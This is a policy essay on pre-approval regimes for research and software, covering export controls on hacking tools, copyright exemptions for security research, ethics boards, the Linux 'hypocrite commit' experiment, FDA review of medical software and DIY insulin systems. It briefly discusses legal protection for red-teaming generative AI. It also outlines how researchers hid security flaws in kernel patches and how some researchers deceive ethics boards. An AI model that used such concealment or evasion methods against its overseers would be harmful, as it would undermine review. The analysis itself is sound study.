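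Mulholland (2016), in *Testimony for the Record*, described a real case at the software company VMware. A researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch company, reported a serious flaw to VMware staff in the United States and Canada, and engineers in India wrote the repair. Mulholland counted the licences this would have required: one from Poland to the Netherlands, one from each of those two countries to the United States, one from the United States to India, and several more for foreign staff in the United States. Mulholland thought the researcher would probably have given up on reporting the flaw.

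These companies all opposed the rule, so they had reason to overestimate how many licences they would need. Commerce expected to issue broad licences covering whole groups of recipients, which would have greatly reduced that number. But a broad licence only helps if the applicant knows the recipients in advance, and a company cannot know who will find the next flaw in its products.

The 2013 text disrupted research even where governments were trying to be lenient. Japan exempted almost every security product and kind of research, according to McGuire, yet in 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest there because its lawyers could not find a quick way to license discoveries made during the contest. Goodwin described this as the cancellation of a conference. According to RCE Security, a researcher's blog, a student could not publish his dissertation in full because the terms were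 unclear. Published research was exempt, so the uncertainty may have harmed him more than the rule itself.

Meanwhile Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the companies the controls were aimed at, a blanket licence to export worldwide, so it had less trouble with the rules than Hewlett-Packard's lawyers did. McGuire also thought that Gamma had opened and closed subsidiaries in several countries partly to avoid export controls.

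### Back to Wassenaar

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in July 2015 and spent months working with companies on better wording. In December, 125 members of Congress asked the White House to step in. Abdollah (2016), in *US to rework arms control rule on exporting hacker tools*, reported that the White House supported making hacking tools available abroad for legitimate security work. By then McGuire had concluded that redrafting in Washington could not fix the 2013 text, because it left out the user's intent, which American negotiators had refused to discuss.

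The United States reopened the text at Wassenaar, and in December 2017 the members published three changes. They limited the controls on tools to those for producing, delivering or exercising "command and control" over intrusion software. They excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* called this a "beachhead" for security research. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) still found many ambiguities in attempts to define a cyber weapon rigorously.

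Both new terms depend on who receives the information and why. Vulnerability disclosure means finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. The definition covers the Polish researcher, but it does not clearly cover two academics who share an exploit to learn how programs fail in general.

### Code, purpose or recipient

Commerce published a new rule in October 2021, more than six years after the first attempt. A tool still came under control because of what it did. But a new exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, let exporters send it to most of the world without applying. These are the results for one penetration-testing program, leaving aside the separate rules for products that contain encryption:

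| Recipient and use | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Private security firm in Germany, ordinary testing | Yes |
| The same firm, if the exporter has reason to know it will break into systems without their owners' permission | No |
| American company's subsidiary in China, ordinary testing | Yes |
| Independent researcher in China, ordinary testing | No |
| The same researcher, to help fix a flaw | Yes |
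| Government agency in China, even to help fix a flaw | No |
| Anyone in Iran | No |

The program is the same in every row of the table. Its code puts it on the control list, and the recipient then decides most cases. Purpose matters only in the remaining few, where it can allow an export to a private researcher or block one to a German firm. This is more workable than the 2015 approach because exporters usually know who their customers are, but neither they nor officials can tell a program's purpose from its code.

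A test based on recipients also has gaps. The 2021 text favours banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies in the restricted countries, but not universities, and it treats government-run research institutions as part of the government. When one company complained that it would have to check for government ties before talking to foreign bug hunters, Commerce agreed that exporters would sometimes have to, and kept the requirement. The final rule in the Federal Register (2022) also closed a loophole that would have let exporters add encryption to a restricted tool and ship it under the now milder encryption rules.

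Only 12 comments arrived this time. Commerce expected 170 extra applications a year from the whole country, far fewer than Symantec alone had predicted in 2015. It put the annual cost at $2,520, which covers half an hour of form-filling per application at $30 an hour but leaves out the time people spend finding out whether they need to apply. For a small research group, that time may be most of the cost. A commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better one.

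### Permission for a class of research

Section 1201 of American copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998, forbids bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The software in a car or a pacemaker is copyrighted, so a researcher who bypasses the lock to look for dangerous flaws can break the law without pirating anything. Congress included an exception for security testing, but it requires authorisation from the computer's owner or operator and has other conditions, and researchers found it hard to rely on.

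Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, can exempt classes of works from the ban if it is harming people who use those works lawfully. An exemption approves a kind of activity in advance, rather than a particular person or program. Supporters must argue for it in each round, but once it is granted, anyone who meets its terms can start work without applying or telling anyone. If there is a dispute, a court decides afterwards whether they met the terms.

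When the security research exemption was introduced in 2015, it covered consumer devices, voting machines, cars and implanted medical devices, and most of it took effect a year later. In 2018 the Librarian of Congress stopped limiting the exemption to listed devices. In 2021 the Librarian also removed the condition that the research break no other law, under which researchers could have lost the exemption over a minor violation of another law.

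The exemption covers bypassing a lock "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research". The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner, must work in an environment designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to improve security. Purpose is the main test, but a judge can also examine whether the researcher met the other conditions, rather than relying only on the researcher's word. The exemption does not let anyone distribute tools for bypassing locks, because Congress gave the Librarian no power over that part of the ban.

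Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the hardware engineer Andrew Huang argued in court that section 1201 and its exemption process were an unconstitutional system for licensing speech, much as Bernstein had argued about the rules on encryption. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected their challenge to the law as a whole in 2024.

In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for a similar exemption for research on generative AI, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can correct it. They wanted it to cover bias and other harmful outputs as well as security flaws. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which the Register must consult, recommended granting it. The Librarian refused after the Register found that researchers'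 main obstacles were companies' terms of service and the threat of losing their accounts, neither of which an exemption from section 1201 would remove.

A researcher who types unusual requests into a chatbot may not be bypassing a digital lock as the law defines it. That reasoning seems right, but it leaves AI researchers with less protection than people who test cars. The existing exemption lets someone who has bought a car examine its software without asking the manufacturer, while most leading AI models run on their developers' computers, where researchers need permission to examine them. The 2024 exemptions expire in October 2027, and the current tenth round of rulemaking will determine what replaces them.

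### Researchers who go ahead anyway

Legal risk changes what researchers do, even when it doesn't stop them. In a 2016 survey of 414 security researchers by a working group convened by the same telecommunications agency, 92% said they generally coordinated with the software's maker in some way when disclosing a flaw. But 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a maker on disclosure. The respondents were volunteers, and researchers who had left the field were unlikely to answer. The 60% figure is still worrying because a researcher who avoids the maker can publish the flaw anonymously, sell it or keep quiet, all of which leave users worse off.

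In 2023, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, so he opened another account to continue, and Midjourney banned that too.

In a 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Southen, Shayne Longpre and more than twenty other researchers asked AI companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect those people from losing their accounts. Several companies already gave selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues worried that companies would select friendly critics.

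The legal promise works much like the copyright exemption, since researchers can begin without permission and answer for their conduct later. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company's automatic filters receive the same requests from a red-teamer as from somebody who wants the harmful answer. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers beforehand, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting is another form of pre-approval and, like the 2021 export rule, relies on knowing who somebody is. An appeal is open to people without an institution, but only after the suspension has interrupted their work.

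Promises by companies cannot bind prosecutors. In 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law over good-faith security research, which it defined using the language of the copyright exemption. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Its definition covers security flaws, so it gives little protection to somebody who tests a chatbot for racial bias.

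## University ethics boards and researchers who avoid them

A university researcher in the United States who wants to experiment on people usually needs permission from an institutional review board, a committee of at least five members that includes a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Boards rarely deal with code, but they have approved research in advance for half a century, and psychologists have studied what researchers do when they think a board is slow or unfair.

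The boards grew out of scandals. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. It did not tell them they had syphilis, and it withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which established the present system of boards. Tuskegee remains the best argument for approval in advance. The doctors believed in the study, their colleagues did not stop it despite decades of published results, and the men could hardly sue over something they knew nothing about.

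Board members apply three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979. AAUP's *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* lists them as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Board members read the protocol, the written plan of the study, to check that people will know what they are agreeing to, that the likely benefits justify the risks, and that the burden doesn't fall unfairly on one group.

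### What counts as research on people

The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, sets out what boards must review. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Purpose therefore matters here too. A teacher who tries two ways of explaining fractions to improve her own lessons is outside the rule, but if she does the same thing to produce a general finding, she is probably inside it.

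Some research on people is exempt because the risk is low, as with most anonymous surveys. The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a project is exempt, but federal guidance advises against letting researchers judge their own. Most universities make them ask the board's office. A researcher may therefore have to wait to hear that no approval is needed, much as Bernstein and Karn waited to learn whether they needed an export licence.

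The office also depends on what the researcher tells it. *More Than Cheating* (Spellecy and May, 2012) describes Gerald Schatten's part in the discredited stem cell research of Hwang Woo-suk. The University of Pittsburgh classed Schatten's work as exempt from full review based on information he had provided.

### The same protocol at 43 clinics

In a 2006 paper, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one low-risk observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted the study, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one refused it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The applications took about 4,680 hours of staff time, more than two years' work for one full-time employee. Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a typical American academic medical centre also spent about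 $740,000 a year running its ethics boards.

Other research has produced results similar to Green's. Spellecy and May cite a review of 43 published studies, which found that boards differ in how they apply the regulations, how long they take and what they decide. Spellecy and May accept some of this variation, because state laws and local populations differ, but they blame part of it on the regulations being too detailed in some places and too vague in others. For example, research on prisoners must fit one of four categories, and some of it needs the approval of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. For adults who have trouble making decisions, the regulations require only "additional safeguards", which each board interprets for itself. Differing demands can also make a trial's results harder to interpret, because each hospital follows slightly different procedures.

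Boards have reason to be cautious because, as Spellecy and May point out, a study that never happens can't hurt a participant. In 2001 a healthy volunteer at Johns Hopkins University died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that the board had approved, and federal officials briefly suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people. Officials have never imposed such a suspension because a board was slow, even when a review took 286 days.

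### Deceiving the board

In *The IRB Paradox*, Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005) argued that ethics boards can encourage some of the dishonesty they exist to prevent. They applied a theory about workplaces called organisational justice. Under this theory, people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if the procedure is consistent, the people in charge treat them with respect, and someone explains the reasons. Researchers who get none of this feel wronged, and some then deceive the board, which rarely finds out.

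The paper describes one researcher who collected her data as ordinary classroom assignments and then asked the board for permission to use existing data. Another wrote long, dull protocols so that nobody would notice what he had left out. A third routinely started before approval because she thought the reviews took too long. In the worst case, a man lost two appeals and then submitted a paper with made-up data, claiming he had followed the procedures the board required.

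The cases show that researchers evade boards for these reasons, but not how often they do so. In an interview, *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), Keith-Spiegel described the cases as anecdotes, mostly from social and behavioural researchers like herself, and thought the extreme ones were less likely in medicine. An interview with Koocher, *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), instead attributes them to an anonymous survey that drew between 400 and 600 replies.

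In 2002, Brian Martinson and colleagues asked American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health about their conduct over the previous three years. Of the 3,247 who replied, 0.3% admitted ignoring major aspects of the rules on human subjects, and 7.6% admitted getting around minor ones. The true figures are probably higher, because some people will not confess even anonymously, and many of these scientists did no research on people and so had no board to evade. Still, if boards rarely catch anyone, the compliance calculation in the first section would predict much more cheating than this.

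For *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010), Martinson and colleagues sent a survey to 5,000 randomly chosen faculty in biomedical and social science departments at 50 leading universities. It asked how fairly they thought their workplaces treated them and how they behaved as researchers. Those who felt fairly treated reported better conduct.

That result fits Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's theory, but it would also appear if people who cut corners called the system unfair to excuse themselves. The result concerns fairness at work in general, and a professor may resent her salary far more than her ethics board.

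An experiment by Keith-Spiegel addresses the first problem. Researchers read a story about an investigator who committed misconduct after a board rejected his proposal. The versions differed in how fairly the board had treated him. Readers of the unfair versions were much more sympathetic to him, although they still disagreed with what he did. Since the experimenters controlled the story, the unfair treatment probably caused the sympathy. But sympathy for a character doesn't show that readers would lie to their own boards. Comparing how similar researchers behave under fast and slow boards would provide better evidence.

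The theory is still plausible, and acting on it would take little effort. Keith-Spiegel wanted boards to explain refusals in writing and to let researchers answer objections. A colleague's board had sent a form letter with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". Koocher had once planned to ask seriously ill adolescents whether they ever worried about dying. A doctor on the board said nobody could ask children that. Koocher's team replied that hundreds of young people had already answered the question without ill effects, and the board let the study go ahead.

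Other researchers look for a board that is more likely to approve their study. Spellecy and May call this "IRB shopping", and the Food and Drug Administration decided not to ban it. They also describe a trial whose sponsors withdrew it from one institution when the board there was about to reject it, so that they would not have to report a rejection to the other boards. They propose that boards presume a consent form is adequate unless they can show that it needs changes.

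A more accommodating ethics board can also be worse at reviewing studies. Couzin-Frankel (2015), in *Human Subjects Protections Under Fire at the University of Minnesota*, reported on an outside panel that examined the university after years of complaints from some of its faculty. The panel found that the university had not reviewed its studies adequately and described a "climate of fear" in the psychiatry department.

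### The 2018 revision

In 2011 the federal government suggested replacing approval with notification for much low-risk research. Researchers would have filed a short form and started at once, and their institutions would have audited some of them later. The government dropped this idea and a later plan for an online tool that would have told researchers whether their study was exempt.

Most institutions have had to follow the final revision, known as the 2018 Common Rule, since January 2019. It exempted more surveys and interviews, as well as "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless experiments such as having adults solve puzzles under different kinds of noise. It also excluded journalism and oral history from the definition of research and ended yearly re-review for most low-risk studies. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies that span several American sites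 have had to use a single board, which should spare a team like Green's most of its 43 reviews.

The wider exemptions save less time than they might, because most universities still want someone to confirm that a study is exempt. Researchers kept complaining. The program chairs of NAACL, a language-technology conference, wrote in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that getting a protocol approved could take several months. Morris, Jussim and colleagues still called for a better balance between boards and investigators in *Science Is the Thing* (2025). Neither complaint measures the revision's effect, and people who are satisfied with their boards seldom write about them.

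### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020 two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested the people who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Anyone can email the maintainers a patch, a small change to the code, and they decide whether to include it. Wu and Lu wanted to know whether an attacker could hide a new security flaw in a patch that repaired something else, which they called a "hypocrite commit".

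Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe the procedure. They searched the kernel for places where all but one of the conditions for a security flaw were already present, and picked three that they could connect to small, real bugs. For each bug, they wrote a fix of fewer than five lines that also introduced the missing condition. They emailed these patches from an account that did not reveal their identities. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch, and sent a correct one.

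The committee that selected papers for IEEE S&P (2021), where Wu and Lu planned to present the work, later found that they had sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. One patch was unrelated to the study, and another turned out to be a valid repair. The maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, though not always because of the hidden flaws. The committee concluded that the experiments gave no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims.

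Wu and Lu did not consult their ethics board beforehand because, they wrote, they did not think the study was human research. The conference accepted the paper, and in November Wu and Lu posted its abstract on Twitter, where other security researchers objected. The conference's chairs asked them to go to the board only after these objections. The board ruled that the study did not involve human subjects, and the conference kept the paper.

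Wu and Lu said they had studied a process, not individuals, and had collected no personal information. This has some basis in the Common Rule, which covers people *about whom* a researcher obtains information. But Wu and Lu deceived the maintainers, whose replies were the experiment's result. The conference committee also found that the board had received too little detail about what Wu and Lu had done.

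The board judged an incomplete description of an experiment that was already over, so the record doesn't show that it missed the danger because the patches looked like ordinary code. Even a well-informed board might have missed the largest risk, because its job is to protect the people in a study. If a flawed patch had reached the kernel, the victims would have been Linux users everywhere. IEEE S&P noted that many of the ethical problems in security research may be completely unfamiliar to ethics boards.

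In *An open letter to the Linux community*, an apology the following April, Lu (2021) explained that the group had not asked the maintainers for permission because they would then have been on the lookout for the patches. Penetration testers avoid this problem by asking the network's owner for permission without warning the staff. Wu and Lu could have approached one or two senior kernel developers in the same way. The 2018 exemption would not have helped them, because it allows deception only if participants agree in advance to be misled. But a board can waive consent for a minimal-risk study that would otherwise be impracticable, and require the researchers to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. IEEE S&P thought a simulated software project would have taught the researchers as much with far less risk.

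By the time of the apology, the maintainers had lost patience. On 6 April 2021 the same group had sent them patches from a new project that used a program to find bugs. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes these patches as honest but superfluous and of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. Maintainers could not tell the senders' intentions from the code. By Wu and Lu's account, maintainers had told them in 2020 that deliberately flawed patches looked good, and eight months later Kroah-Hartman mistook honest patches for sabotage.

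Kernel developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university. According to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*, 349 were correct, 39 still needed repair, and most of the rest had already been corrected or become obsolete. The developers found no sign of malice in any of the 435. One developer, Machek (2021), pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021, and asked whether the kernel community owed it an apology too.

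Wu and Lu withdrew their paper before the conference could vote on retracting it. IEEE S&P then announced its own ethics committee, which can reject a paper even if a university board has approved the research. The committee includes people who understand computer security, but they see the work only after the experiment is over. The NAACL chairs, who had just tried something similar, concluded that ethics review should happen as far as possible before anyone submits a paper, ideally while the researchers are still designing the study.

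## Medical software and patients who did not wait for approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and a program can be a medical device on its own. Under American law, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A spreadsheet that divides one number by another is not a device, but it becomes one if a company sells it to calculate insulin doses. The definition depends on purpose, which the NSA had wanted officials to ignore when they controlled encryption. Purpose is easier to judge in medicine because a company that sells software to hospitals has to tell them what it is for, and the FDA can read what the company tells them.

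### What Congress excluded in 2016

Doctors use a lot of software to help them decide what to do, from reminders about vaccinations to warnings that two drugs interact badly. In December 2016 Congress removed some of this "clinical decision support" from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the four conditions a program must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, who must be able to check the reasons for them so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

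The FDA treats one laboratory measurement of blood glucose as medical information, but it treats a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses the pattern as a device. It admits that the two kinds of data lie on a continuum. A program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose is also a device, because the patient uses it herself and has little time to check the answer.

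The FDA revised its guidance on software that advises doctors on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The 2022 version had treated software that gave a doctor one answer, rather than a list of options, as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the other conditions are met. For example, a company doesn't need review to sell doctors a program that predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance doesn't specify how far ahead a prediction must look to escape review, and that the FDA can withdraw its leniency at any time.

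Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the changes helpful clarifications that fall short of fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger were more worried that unvalidated risk scores could hurt patients. Their worry has some basis. Without FDA review, the software company Epic had supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. The 2026 guidance still counts sepsis alarms as devices.

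### Three routes to market

Most devices that need review go through a process called 510(k), in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

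The fees below come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply until September 2027. The waiting times come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and cover applications from fiscal year 2024, nearly all of which now have a decision. The premarket approval figure includes some major changes to approved devices and leaves out the few cases that went to an advisory panel.

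| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 144, of which 69 with the applicant |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | Goal of 150 days with the FDA for 70% of requests |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 320, of which 149 with the applicant |

The De Novo goal comes from Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*. On the other two routes, applicants spent almost half the wait answering the FDA's questions, so hiring more reviewers would shorten only part of it.

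The FDA accepted 3,462 510(k) applications for review that year. It cleared 2,886 devices and refused 141. Applicants withdrew another 230 applications, and the agency deleted 195, typically because the applicant had stopped replying. Withdrawals and deletions together were three times as common as refusals, so counting only refusals understates how many products review keeps off the market. Some of those products were presumably dangerous, but others may have been good devices whose makers ran out of money.

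Waits have grown since. An analysis by the investment bank BTIG, reported in MedTech Dive (2026), found that devices cleared through 510(k) in the first half of 2026 took about 156 days on average. Premarket approvals averaged 599 days, up from about 402 a year earlier, although a few very slow cases raised the average. BTIG counted the time to final approval, while the FDA's own figures count the time to the first decision, which can come much earlier. The agency had cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and was trying to hire over 2,000 people. The cuts may explain part of the delay, since a small loss of capacity can make a queue much longer.

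The FDA has nevertheless authorised many AI systems. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 devices on the agency's list, none of which used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. About three-quarters are for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). When the list had 1,247 entries, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% came through 510(k). Most of the programs the agency approves do one task, such as finding a bleed on a brain scan, and resemble programs it has approved before.

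Researchers who want to test an unapproved device on patients have a separate route, which requires an ethics board's approval. If the device poses a significant risk, they also need the FDA's approval, and can start 30 days after it receives their application unless it objects. Nobody has to judge whether the software is "really" research, because the study has a written protocol, a limited number of participants and nothing on sale. This route is little help to a patient who wants to use the software for the rest of her life.

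### Automated insulin from shared code

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use glucose from food, so they have to supply it themselves many times a day. Too little insulin over time damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and a severe shortage causes diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours.

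By 2013 many people with diabetes wore an insulin pump and a sensor that measured their glucose every five minutes, but they had to read the sensor and adjust the pump themselves, including at night. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, was afraid she would sleep through her monitor's alarm. She and Scott Leibrand wrote software that made the alarm louder and predicted her glucose, and later connected it to her pump. In 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS, the open artificial pancreas system. That year Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed Loop, an iPhone app that does a similar job. The FDA did not approve a comparable commercial system, made by Medtronic, until September 2016.

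In a simplified example of how Loop works, a woman's glucose is 150 mg/dL. The app estimates that her lunch will add 60 and that insulin already in her body will take away 50, so it predicts 160. Her target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50, so she needs one extra unit. The app sends the pump a temporary instruction to deliver it over the next half hour. Five minutes later it gets a new reading and recalculates. If it predicts that her glucose will fall too low, it reduces or stops the insulin. If the phone loses contact, the instruction expires and the pump goes back to its usual rate. She still has to enter what she eats.

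At first, Loop could control only certain old Medtronic pumps, which accepted radio commands without checking who had sent them. Patients looked for these pumps second-hand because of this flaw. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled them, and the FDA warned that somebody nearby could use the same flaw to change a patient's insulin dose. By then Loop also worked with a newer pump, the Omnipod.

### Why publishing instructions was different

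The OpenAPS and Loop developers could not claim that their code had no medical purpose, because a program that controls an insulin pump is plainly meant to treat disease. But the 510(k) requirement applies to people who put devices on the market "for commercial distribution". The developers published code and instructions, and nobody sold patients a finished device; each patient had to assemble the system, or build the app, for her own use.

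The developers could also have argued that their instructions were speech, as Bernstein and Junger did about encryption. The Junger ruling would have weakened that argument, because it lets courts consider what code does, and this code doses a drug that can kill. The FDA never made the developers test that argument in court.

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against unauthorised diabetes devices. *FDA issues warning on use of unauthorized devices for diabetes management* (Mathias, 2019) reports that the agency said some manufacturers were marketing such devices illegally, and separately mentioned that patients were combining devices themselves. The agency did not threaten to penalise those patients.

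Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) describes the one serious accident that the warning followed. A patient had an approved glucose sensor but used an unauthorised program to turn its signal into glucose values. The values were repeatedly too high, and an automated system gave so much insulin in response that the patient needed medical treatment. In the example above, a reading 100 points too high would turn one extra unit of insulin into three. A review of the whole system should look for this kind of fault, because a dosing program can do its sums correctly and still cause an overdose if its glucose readings are wrong.

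The lack of approval discouraged doctors more than patients. According to a commentary cited in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023), wider use depended on clinicians willing to learn about the systems and support their patients. Up to 9,000 people were using Loop by February 2020, judging by sales of the radio bridge it needed.

### What the studies found

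The best evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The researchers assigned 44 patients to an Android app with the OpenAPS algorithm and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. About half of the 97 were children aged 7 to 15. Over 24 weeks, the share of time that patients' glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the app and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day.

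Two people using the app left the trial because of connection problems. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) or ketoacidosis. This is reassuring, but 44 people over 24 weeks add up to only about 20 years of use, so the true rate could still be as high as about 15 severe events per 100 years of use. Lewis, who helped create OpenAPS, was one of the trial's authors, although random assignment limits how much an author's hopes can affect the result.

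*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new American users of Loop, an app that automates insulin delivery, for six months. The patients were aged 1 to 71 and set Loop up themselves with help from other users. An ethics board approved the study, although the FDA had not approved Loop. Among participants with baseline data, average time in the target blood glucose range rose from 67% to 73%, a gain of about an hour and a half a day. No participant had a confirmed case of ketoacidosis.

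Thirty-five people had a total of 51 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, five of which involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. Lum and colleagues attributed one episode to Loop, and it involved neither. The rate during the study was 18.7 per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before it. Loop probably caused only part of that fall. Participants reported the earlier episodes from memory, while staff reviewed the later ones, and people may be more likely to try a new system after a few bad months. The rate during the study was higher than in trials of commercial systems, perhaps because the study asked about episodes every week and included people with recent severe ones.

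The study had no control group, and its participants were unusually well placed to manage the software. Of those who gave their income, 70% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. The analysis excluded another 241 people who enrolled, mostly because they supplied too little data, and they might well include someone who had a frightening night with Loop.

More recent findings are consistent with this. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, compared young people in British Columbia who used open-source systems with others who used a commercial one and found similar glucose control, though the patients were not randomly assigned. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, describe a randomised trial with 20 participants that raised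 no safety concerns.

### Two years for Tidepool

Tidepool, a non-profit, decided to seek FDA approval for Loop so that doctors could prescribe it. Some of its staff worked on the observational study, and Tidepool planned to support its application with that data, which came from patients who had used Loop without waiting for approval.

Tidepool applied in December 2020, and the FDA cleared its version in January 2023. The review took about 25 months, including any time Tidepool spent answering questions, compared with a usual average of under five. Patients still couldn't use the app after clearance, because Tidepool needed a company to sell a compatible pump. One went on sale in 2025, ten years after Loop first appeared. Throughout that time, anyone willing to follow the instructions could use the free version.

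Users benefited from those extra years of better glucose control, and the FDA's tolerance looks sensible in hindsight. But the agency could not have known this in 2015, because the observational study did not begin enrolling people until 2019, when thousands may already have been relying on the software. The patients were taking the risk mainly for themselves or their children, so they had a strong reason to notice mistakes. A company selling to strangers would have had less reason to be careful, and the FDA was right to treat it more strictly.

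### Software that changes after approval

Under the ordinary rules, a company needs a new 510(k) for any change to a cleared program that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained an AI model every month and needed clearance for each version would pay about $344,000 a year in standard fees. At 144 days per decision, it would usually have four or five versions under review at once, while patients used a model that the developer had already improved several times.

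In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a program that finds lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. In the plan, the company would state which scans it will use for testing, how many tumours the new version must find, and what happens if that version falls short. If the company wanted the program to diagnose pneumonia as well, it would have to apply again.

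This approach seems to suit software with a stable task, and it lets companies fix faults faster. It relies on the company to follow its own plan, although FDA inspectors can check the records later. It is much less useful for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know what a new version can do until training ends. Loop's users have no such plan. Several variants of the app were in use during the observational study alone, and any user can change the code at any time.

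### How far AI models resemble drugs

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared reviewing advanced AI models before release to the FDA's review of drugs. Thalidomide is the best argument for the comparison. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the drug because its American distributor had not shown that it was safe. In other countries it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Buyers could not have discovered the danger, and no lawsuit could undo the harm. Frontier AI developers also know far more about their products than the public does, and there are few enough developers that an agency could find them. A fee like the one for premarket approval would be tiny next to their training costs.

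Castro, who works on technology policy, rejects the comparison in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, arguing that drugs act physically on the body, while AI models are information products, closer to publishing or speech. This distinction looks too simple in the case of Loop, whose code is information when somebody reads it but changes a patient's blood sugar once she connects it to a pump. An AI model that can operate other software or machinery can also have physical effects.

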